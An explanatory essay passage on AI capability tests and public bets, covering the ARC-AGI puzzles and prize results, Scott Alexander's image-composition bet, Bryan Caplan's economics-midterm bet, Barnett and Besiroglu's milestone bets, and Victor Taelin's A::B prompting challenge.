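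In several of these tasks, an easier task interferes with the intended one. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Somewhat larger models have learned the famous saying or the usual value of π, which leads them to the wrong answer.

That account suggests that a larger model might learn to ignore the distraction, and this often happened. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2023), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on Google models trained with five times as much computing as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose, and on the last they rose throughout. Showing the model one worked example or having it reason step by step helped further.

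The entrants had correctly described every model that the organisers tried. But within about a year, the trend of larger models doing worse had failed to hold on seven of the eleven tasks. McKenzie and colleagues warned in their paper that trends across model sizes predict the behaviour of larger models less reliably than people had thought.

### A grid puzzle, step by step

The largest prizes for beating a test set have been for solving puzzles that François Chollet, a French software engineer then at Google, published in 2019. He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1.

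Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an "input" and an "output", then one more input without its output. In one of the simpler public puzzles, the inputs contain green lines on a black background. In the outputs, the green lines are unchanged and the black cells inside closed green loops have turned yellow. Where a loop has a gap, the inside stays black. The solver works out this rule, checks it against every pair, and applies it to the last input to draw the whole output grid. Every cell must be right, and the solver gets two guesses.

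A grid can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering one puzzle's rule does not help with the next. The puzzles need no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, shapes and symmetry. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), whose authors include Chollet, reports that people take on average about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

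### Chollet's claim about scaling

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the essay that came with the puzzles, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He preferred to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In his view, a language model mostly retrieves and blends patterns from its training text, so it should fail on a puzzle unlike anything in that text, however easy the puzzle is. A larger model would have more patterns to retrieve but would still lack the ability to solve such a puzzle.

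This is a claim about what a method cannot do, and for about five years the scores supported it. *ARC-AGI-2* notes that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on the puzzles stayed near 34%. That score did not come from a plain language model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used directly, got about 5%.

### The ARC Prize and its rules

The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations on grids. In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million. The largest part, $600,000, was for the first team to reach 85%.

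ARC Prize set rules for the systems as well as the score. Entries run on Kaggle's computers without internet access, so they cannot call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. The rules also limit hardware and running time. Teams must publish their code under a free licence before they learn their official score, and any other software they use must also be open.

A team called MindsAI had the highest score on the secret puzzles in 2024, 55.5%, but did not publish its code. Under these rules, the prize for the best score therefore went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its model on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners in early December and did not award the $600,000 grand prize.

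### Scores since 2020

On 20 December 2024, the organisers reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on semi-private puzzles at a cost of about $20 each. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. That passed the 85% mark, but o3 could not have won the prize because it ran on OpenAI's computers, its code was secret, its budget was far above the limit and the contest had closed in November. In March 2025 the foundation moved the contest to a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, so nobody ever won the grand prize on the original puzzles.

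| Puzzles and date | System | Score | Cost | Eligible for the prize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2020 | Kaggle winner | About 20% | Within contest limits | Yes, in an earlier contest |
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2024 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | Within contest limits | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% | About $20 a puzzle | No |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | Thousands of dollars a puzzle | No |
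| ARC-AGI-2, November 2025 | NVARC, a team from Nvidia | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | About $14 a puzzle | No |
| ARC-AGI-2, December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% | Within contest limits | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not comparable | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | About $475 a game | No |
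| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% | About $340 a game | No |
| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | Tufa Labs | 72.56% | Within contest limits | Yes, but short of the grand prize |

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid, but its rules have several steps. Its first contest ended in November 2025 with 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Again, no one won the grand prize (ARC Prize, 2025). Commercial models scored far higher at a higher price, and by March 2026 The Decoder was calling the first two versions of the test effectively saturated, although the best score eligible for the prize was still 24%.

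The prize was won later that year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the fully private puzzles, and three other teams also passed 85%. All of their solutions are public and run offline. A free system therefore scored well above 85% about ten months after a commercial one scored around that level.

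*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. Simon Frieder started from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). He compressed it to fit on four modest graphics processors, and the entry had twelve hours to complete the whole test. Several copies of the model wrote small programs to turn inputs into outputs and ran them on the examples, and another copy inspected and revised their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the leaderboard that teams could see during the contest.

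Chen's grand prize would have been paid even for a much lower score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which gives the terms as of March, promised the top award to the best eligible entry because 2026 was the puzzles' last year in the contest. Only a bonus required a score of 85%. The March terms offered $200,000 to the first team to reach it, but Faisal reports that the four teams shared $150,000. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) correctly calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI grand prize anyone has won, but the score is better evidence of the system's ability than the award is.

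### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

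The score measures how few moves a system needs compared with people who are also new to the game. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of moves by the system's number and squares the result:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)².

A system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The formula caps the credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A system that finished that level in three times the human number of moves and then got stuck would score about 0.7%.

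This makes the launch scores look worse than they were. The best commercial models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which the foundation compared with a human score of 100%. A model that scored 0.5% may have been learning something in many of the games, but slowly. It was still far behind the people who took the test, most of whom needed only a few minutes per game.

The human score of 100% means that every game is within human reach, though a typical person might fail some of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. ARC-AGI-2 similarly required at least two people to solve each puzzle. The foundation put the average participant's score there at 60%, so Chen's program did far better than the average person on that test.

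The best verified score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They reported 99% on the 25 public games using a harness, which is software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it.

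That result is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Zeng and colleagues did not replay human moves, but they used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which gave the system extra attempts that the human players did not have.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games, for about $19,000 in all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists its results in the standard set-up as 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because a model that reasons more finishes in fewer moves. By December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%.

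The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, under limits similar to those on Frieder's entry for the games, which ran for nine hours on one graphics processor. The foundation paid out nearly $1 million of the $2 million on offer across all its 2026 contests. Machines have beaten the test, but none that can run offline on one processor has done so yet. The unclaimed prize therefore doesn't prove that AI cannot learn a new game.

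### What the high scores mean

Chollet never treated solving the puzzles as proof of human-level intelligence. When o3 passed 85%, he called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said it was not AGI and still failed some very easy puzzles. He credited the improvement to test-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, rather than to model size. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the same explanation and adds that models without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version in March 2026.

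So whether he was right depends on how broadly one reads his claim. The narrow version, that scaling up training on text will not be enough, has held up well. The broader version that many people took away, that language models cannot solve these puzzles, was wrong by the end of 2024, because o3 is a language model with further training. A small result from 2026 also fits the narrow version. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the previous year's winner.

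That result also fits a less flattering explanation, that training for the puzzles raises scores on them. Marcus complained in December 2024 that OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles and then compared it with models that had not been trained on them. Training on those puzzles was fair, since the foundation publishes them for that purpose, but the comparison was unfair.

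The foundation now makes a stronger version of the complaint itself. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Most of the secret puzzles then resemble ones the model has trained on, even though they remain secret. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a grid of numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but nobody had mentioned them or ARC to the model.

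This shows that the model had learned the puzzle format well, but not how much that raised its score. The objection also applies to winners under the prize rules, because NVARC took first place in 2025 partly by training on synthetic puzzles. Anyone who rejects a commercial model's result because it trained on similar puzzles would also have to reject much of the progress that the prize paid for.

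OpenAI makes the opposite criticism, that the test made its models look worse than they were. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-open mathematical problems, did so badly on simple games. The standard set-up kept the model's replies from one move to the next but discarded the reasoning behind them. Its score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense it when it grew too long.

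The foundation used a bare set-up because it wanted to measure the model and not the ingenuity of people who build harnesses. Its early tests supported this concern. One outside harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another. But researchers had built that harness around a few of the games. The settings that OpenAI turned on contain nothing about any game, and the human players were also allowed to remember what they had been thinking. OpenAI has the better argument, and the foundation has since published scores for both set-ups.

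The choice of set-up still affects which model scores highest. In December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard set-up with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in that set-up and 97.5% when it could keep its reasoning.

Chollet produces a new version of ARC-AGI each time machines beat one, so critics can also accuse him of moving the goalposts, but he announced this policy in advance. In December 2024 he wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could still devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the interesting figure is how long each version lasts. Machines took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about eleven months to come within half a point of it on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months to match the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3.

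The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal says it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In April 2026 the foundation still described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as well out of reach. By December it was citing the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI can work through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. Most people don't find it easy to invent new ideas, so if the new test requires this, the foundation will have given up its rule that the puzzles be easy for people, which made the earlier ones striking.

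## Bets over exams, pictures and benchmark scores

Two people who bet on AI's abilities rarely have the means to build a secret test set like Chollet's, so they use a few written prompts, a professor's old exams, or the scores that AI companies publish on other people's tests. Doubters made one bet of each kind between April 2022 and January 2023. In all three they underestimated how fast AI would improve, though for different reasons.

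### Five pictures

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in spring 2022, usually drew the right things but combined them wrongly. When a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick often ended up on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and how they fit together. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes. A reader called Vitor thought the mistakes went to "the very heart of the issue", because DALL-E had no internal model of the world. He believed truly solving the problem would be about as hard as building human-level AI, and he offered to bet on it.

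Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* explains why he accepted. He had tested a newer version of GPT-3 on fifteen text prompts that Gary Marcus had published as examples of failures by OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. By his own marking, the newer version got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 prompts. He concluded that the next model or two usually fixes the failures that critics point out.

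Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts in June 2022. On 1 June 2025 they would use the best image model either could access, chosen by Alexander, to make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

The stake was $100. Alexander, a party to the bet, quotes terms under which the loser pays that sum, and he ended his victory post by asking Vitor for it. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI systems, put the stake at $3,000.

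Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the bet easier for Alexander to win than the words "every particular" suggest. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct picture in ten tries, and so about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Vitor later wrote that he had noticed this soon after making the bet but would not have tried to pull out because of it.

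In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. Google had let him try the unreleased model, which would not draw people, so he had replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. He was generous in counting the third success, since the "farmer" was a robot in a small hat. By his count another Google model, Parti, passed two prompts, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed none.

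Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, asked his raters to look at the pictures. Some first saw the pictures without the prompts and tried to guess what the user had asked for. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a fox wearing lipstick. This was a good test because raters who don't know the prompt can't read missing details into the picture. Ten raters then compared the pictures with the prompts. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but the ten split evenly on the llama, whose bell looked to some of them like a globe, and they rejected the other three scenes. Chen had no role under the terms of the bet, but Alexander accepted the score of one out of five and agreed to wait.

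Surge repeated the exercise in January 2024. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had passed two prompts and that none of Midjourney's fifty pictures was right. DALL-E 3 came close on the fox prompt. Chen showed the two best attempts to professional image-prompt writers, again without the original prompt. One described the fox in the first picture as floating beside the astronaut, and another mistook the lipstick in the second for a cherry.

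Forecasters had expected the bet to be over by then. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had a combined estimate of 90% from 85 forecasters, and users of prediction markets had put the chance at 62%. People who followed AI closely had expected too much of it, at least by the standard of a strict judge.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
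|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 pictures) | Fail | Pass |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass (9 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Raters split | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Fail | Pass |
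| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | Fail | Pass (2 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Judge | Surge's raters | Surge's raters | Alexander | Alexander and Gwern |

By his count, Alexander could have claimed the bet in December 2024, but he could not reach Chen to confirm the score, so he waited for the deadline. On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which passed all five on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander wrote about the bet in July 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

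Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly to suit the models, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting him. Alexander had written in the victory post that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that Vitor was right and apologised. The change did not affect the result, because the later models were willing to draw people.

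### Does winning the bet show that AI can compose a picture?

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but objected to Alexander's description of it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on pictures made to match them. Success on a few known prompts does not establish a general skill.

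He also tried new prompts. In one, he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Each error made the character or object look more normal than he had asked for. Similarly, models in the Inverse Scaling Prize gave the famous ending of a saying when the user had asked for a different one.

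Marcus's point about contamination is the weaker one. Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had reported one such success, a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on top of the frisbee.

Marcus had a stronger case about mastery, and the best evidence for his view comes from Alexander's own post. Alexander asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. Most of these details come from the original prompts. GPT-4o had managed them when each scene contained a few, but it could not put them all into one picture.

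That failure does not support Vitor's original claim, though. A model that gets each detail right 95% of the time will get all the details right in 86% of scenes with three details, but in only 70% of scenes with seven. Such a model will fail on long prompts fairly often even if it lacks nothing fundamental, and it will fail less often as its error rate falls. Alexander compared GPT-4o to a person who has heard a long request once and has to draw it from memory. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that the model can access the prompt the whole time. A human illustrator would check the drawing against the request and correct it. Alexander expected models to improve once they could draw a picture in stages and check each stage.

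Marcus challenged Alexander to a new bet, predicting that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had turned down a similar offer in 2022 because he agreed that critics would keep finding plenty of problems. Marcus also conceded that year, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, that Alexander's argument was true as far as it went. They disagree about whether the failures reveal a permanent limit, and a bet on whether failures will exist in 2027 cannot settle that. A bet on a fixed set of long, secret prompts, with a stated number of details in each, would come closer to settling it.

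### Six midterms

The economist Bryan Caplan's bet began with a claim by his colleague Alex Tabarrok that existing AI could beat most of their economics students. In January 2023 Caplan gave OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics and marked its answers as he would a student's. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone unimpressed by a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that a D was impressive in some sense, but he could not get excited about it yet.

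Matthew Barnett, who then studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, read this and challenged him. Barnett wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets. Caplan (2023) gives the terms in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks the answers on the scale he uses for students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500.

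Caplan is therefore both a party to the bet and the examiner. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accept, who can throw out an exam if it was flawed or the marking was unfair. Caplan's next most recent midterm then replaces it. If the appeal judge excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

Barnett paid his $500 at the start. Caplan did not say whether Barnett would get this money back plus another $500 if he won, but the bet would make no sense for Barnett otherwise. On that reading, he paid $500 in 2023 for a chance at $1,000 in 2029. If he could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, his $500 would have grown to about $633, so he needed roughly a 63% chance of winning to break even. Caplan wrote that he had adjusted the terms for expected inflation.

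OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader gave it the same midterm. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73. An A began at 60, and only three of his students had scored higher. Barnett had run the exam separately and had given GPT-4 a 66, trying to match Caplan's strict marking. In both runs, GPT-4 did worst on a question about licensing car mechanics, where it failed to work out that wages must rise when supply falls and demand stays the same.

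Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had been a coin toss between A and B, the AI would have earned at least five As in six about 11% of the time, so he had been nearly 90% sure of winning. Three months after making the bet, he thought he had a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck. His chance would be about that if the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

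Caplan first suspected contamination, because he had posted the exam and his model answers on his blog. Knowledgeable friends assured him that GPT-4's training data was older than the post. To check for himself, he gave GPT-4 the midterm from his new course on economic problems and public policy, for which he had no earlier exams. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

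The new exam rules out memorised answers, but some of Caplan's readers doubted that it measured economics, complaining that several questions asked for his own opinions. GPT-4 lost marks on one of these for not explaining that a universal basic income experiment is useful for persuading the policy's supporters that it is misguided. GPT-4 still got an A, although this kind of marking would, if anything, make that harder for a machine that gives balanced answers.

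Caplan has apparently neither conceded nor held the six-exam test, so the bet is formally open until January 2029. He has a reason to wait, because Barnett paid him in advance and, as Caplan noted in 2023, inflation was reducing the real value of anything he might have to repay. He now seems unlikely to win. The midterm that GPT-4 passed would have been easy for the models of 2026, and Barnett may choose any system available on the day of the test.

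### Seven milestones

Nine months before he challenged Caplan, Barnett had offered to bet on the other side. In April 2022 somebody on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who would later bet against Daniel Litt, thought this was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of them.

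They offered even odds for the period up to 1 January 2026. For the period up to 1 January 2030, they offered odds of three to one in their own favour. They would pay $500 if they lost and collect $1,500 if they won, so they needed a 25% chance of winning to break even, and their opponent needed 75%.

Readers complained that the offer did not really test the post it answered, because someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could consistently refuse any bet that required 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so someone who expected AGI soon should consider them far more likely than AGI itself. His answer is reasonable, since two of the seven milestones would have been enough.

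A second complaint was that people who expect AI to upend the world soon have little use for winnings that arrive afterwards, and that the 2030 bet would lock up $1,500 for nearly eight years to earn $500. Some readers suggested paying the pessimist first, as Caplan had done in an earlier bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a series of two-year contracts. They eventually made two bets, one for each date. Barnett was surprised afterwards that so few people had wanted to bet against them.

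| Milestone | What the terms required | Met by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject | Unclear: GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, but companies rarely publish all 57 scores |
| Size of a training run | More than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices, for one model | Unclear: companies seldom disclose what a run costs |
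| MATH, problems from school mathematics contests | More than 90% without a calculator | Yes, in May 2024, when Google reported 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics |
| APPS, programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems right with a single answer | Unclear: developers had moved on to newer coding tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A clear ability to win a gold medal | Yes, in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores |
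| Dishwashing robot | Fewer than 1% errors, in under 120% of the average human time | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, by Tesla's own figures | No |

Barnett lost confidence in his bets within three months. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematics, scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the questions for the first time. Until then he had relied on the creators' description of the test as difficult and on the hard examples that people liked to quote. Many of the questions needed only a standard formula. The old record came from GPT-2, a small model even then, so it was a poor guide to what the language models of 2022 could do. He now put his chances at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one, the break-even point for each.

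He went through the other milestones that autumn and found similar mistakes. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%, and the existing trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years. The computing used for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, which would multiply it by 128 over the remaining three and a half years. A paper from Google DeepMind had shown that a program could pass every APPS test and still be wrong. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone on which he still thought he and Besiroglu had been right.

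Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December, though neither had lost by then. Commenters were already arguing about GPT-4's scores on individual MMLU subjects, and about whether a British government plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer met the training-run condition. It did not, because the terms counted the cost of one run, not the price of the machine. Barnett did not want to face years of people declaring victory early, and he thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to give it back if the world turned out better than expected.

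The concessions proved right, though perhaps later than either man expected. On the clearest evidence, AI reached the second milestone only in July 2025, more than two years after Barnett conceded and about five months before the deadline. Even that date could have been disputed, because the terms excluded results from models that had trained on the test questions. In early 2024 researchers found that models did worse on altered versions of MATH problems, possibly because the models had trained on the originals. The altered problems might also have been harder, since contest writers choose numbers that work out neatly. Barnett and Besiroglu avoided that argument by conceding.

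Barnett lost but still did not think the original alarm had been justified. He distinguished AI that scores very highly on college exams from AI that radically transforms human life. His median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2025 for the first and from about 2070 to 2047 for the second. The milestones tested abilities much closer to the first.

### What the doubters took for granted

Vitor assumed that the mistakes he saw in 2022 were built into the approach. He had good evidence about DALL-E 2 but much less about its successors, and Turing had described people making the same kind of inference after seeing only machines with tiny memories. The method then changed. DALL-E 2 passed a summary of the prompt to a separate image generator, while GPT-4o produces pictures with the same network that handles text. Alexander had guessed that a better language model would solve most of the problem,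 and the result fits his guess. Surge had described his position more strongly, saying he thought bigger but not fundamentally different models would fix such errors. Because the method changed, the bet did not test that claim. Vitor could still argue that truly solving the problem requires a model of the world, and that he was wrong only to think that these five prompts required one. The designers of the Winograd schemas made the same mistake about what their pronoun questions required.

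Caplan reasoned from a base rate, the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies promise too much and deliver too little. One of his readers objected that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right most of the time but miss every technology that matters. The 95% figure also had little bearing on Caplan's bet, because AI could have disappointed its enthusiasts and still passed an economics exam. Alexander used a base rate too. He drew it from only a few cases, but they were much closer to the question, because he looked at known failures of one line of AI models and how long each had lasted. Caplan had similar evidence available, since ten years earlier no program could have given a coherent answer to his exam, let alone earned a D.

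Barnett and Besiroglu had not noticed that their bet depended on progress slowing, and they had no theory that it would. This was the easiest of the three errors to avoid, because the MATH questions and the growth in computing were public and quick to check. Barnett's review then went slightly too far the other way. He decided that he had also been careless about Tesla, because self-driving was already quite good and 100,000 miles is not very far. But neither that milestone nor the dishwashing robot had been achieved when the deadline passed.

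## Cash dares to language models

A cash dare covers only existing systems and usually ends within days, whereas Scott Alexander had three years to find an image model that could draw the scenes in his bet. Anyone can accept the dare, and challengers risk only their time and the cost of running the model. The offerer can lose money but cannot win any.

A dare is a good way to find out whether any model can do a task, since many strangers can try different prompts and models and one success is enough. An unbeaten dare is much weaker evidence that none can, because too few people may have seen it before it ended.

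### The A::B puzzle

In early April 2024 Victor Taelin, the programmer who offered to bet that his company would build AGI, posted what he called "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve" on X. By GPTs he meant all language models built on the transformer, a type of neural network. The Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* reproduces the post. Taelin wrote that most children could learn the puzzle in a minute and that every existing AI failed it. He took this as proof that GPTs could not reason beyond their training data and would never develop new science.

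The puzzle uses four symbols, which Taelin calls tokens: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. A problem is a row of them. Whenever the # marks of two neighbours face each other, the solver applies one of the four rules in Taelin's *GPTs dumb*:

| Neighbours | Replace with |
|---|---|
| `A# #A` | nothing |
| `B# #B` | nothing |
| `A# #B` | `#B A#` |
| `B# #A` | `#A B#` |

In the row `B# A# #B #A B#`, only the second and third symbols, `A# #B`, have their marks facing each other. They change places, which gives `B# #B A# #A B#`. Now `B# #B` disappears, leaving `A# #A B#`. Then `A# #A` disappears, and the answer is `B#`.

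In effect, symbols with the mark on the right travel right and the others travel left. When two meet, they cancel if their letters match and pass each other if not. The longest 12-symbol problem has six right-moving symbols with one letter followed by six left-moving symbols with the other, and takes 6 × 6 = 36 steps. An average problem takes about six steps. Each symbol has only one mark and can face only one neighbour at a time, so the order of the steps does not affect the answer.

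### The terms and the win

Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered $10,000 for a prompt that would get a model to solve at least 45 out of 50 random 12-symbol problems. Entrants could use any public transformer model already on the market. The prompt could contain anything, including code and worked examples, up to 8,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. The model had to give its whole answer in one response of at most 32,000 tokens. Entrants could not train the model on the problem, connect it to the internet or let it run code.

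To stop entrants from copying each other, Taelin had each one post a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt that identifies it without revealing it, and publish the prompt itself at the deadline on 10 April. The entrant with the earliest hash of a working prompt would win. The rules included a request not to ask Taelin to bet on anything.

A user called Bob (@futuristfrog) won well before the deadline. *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, an issue of the newsletter AINews, reported that the best models had solved only about 10% of problems at first and that entrants passed 90% within 48 hours. Taelin's announcement that somebody had beaten the challenge supports the 90% figure, since the winner had to solve 45 of 50 problems. The 10% figure has no such support, and the newsletter does not give the length of the problems or the prompt used to get it.

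The pass mark was also a little looser than it looks, because Taelin let people enter as often as they liked. A prompt that solves 85% of random problems has about a 22% chance of getting 45 or more out of 50 on each try. Even so, solving 85% would have been far better than he had said a model could do.

### How the prompts worked

Taelin's original prompt gave the rules and one example and asked the model to work step by step. At each step the model had to find a pair whose marks faced each other, choose the right rule and copy the rest of the row correctly. Reshetnikov (2024) published an explanation by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of its own failed attempts, in which the model wrote that it had picked the wrong pairs, missed its mistakes and might be running into limits of its design. A model's account of its own errors is weak evidence, and entrants solved the challenge with Claude 3 Opus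 within days.

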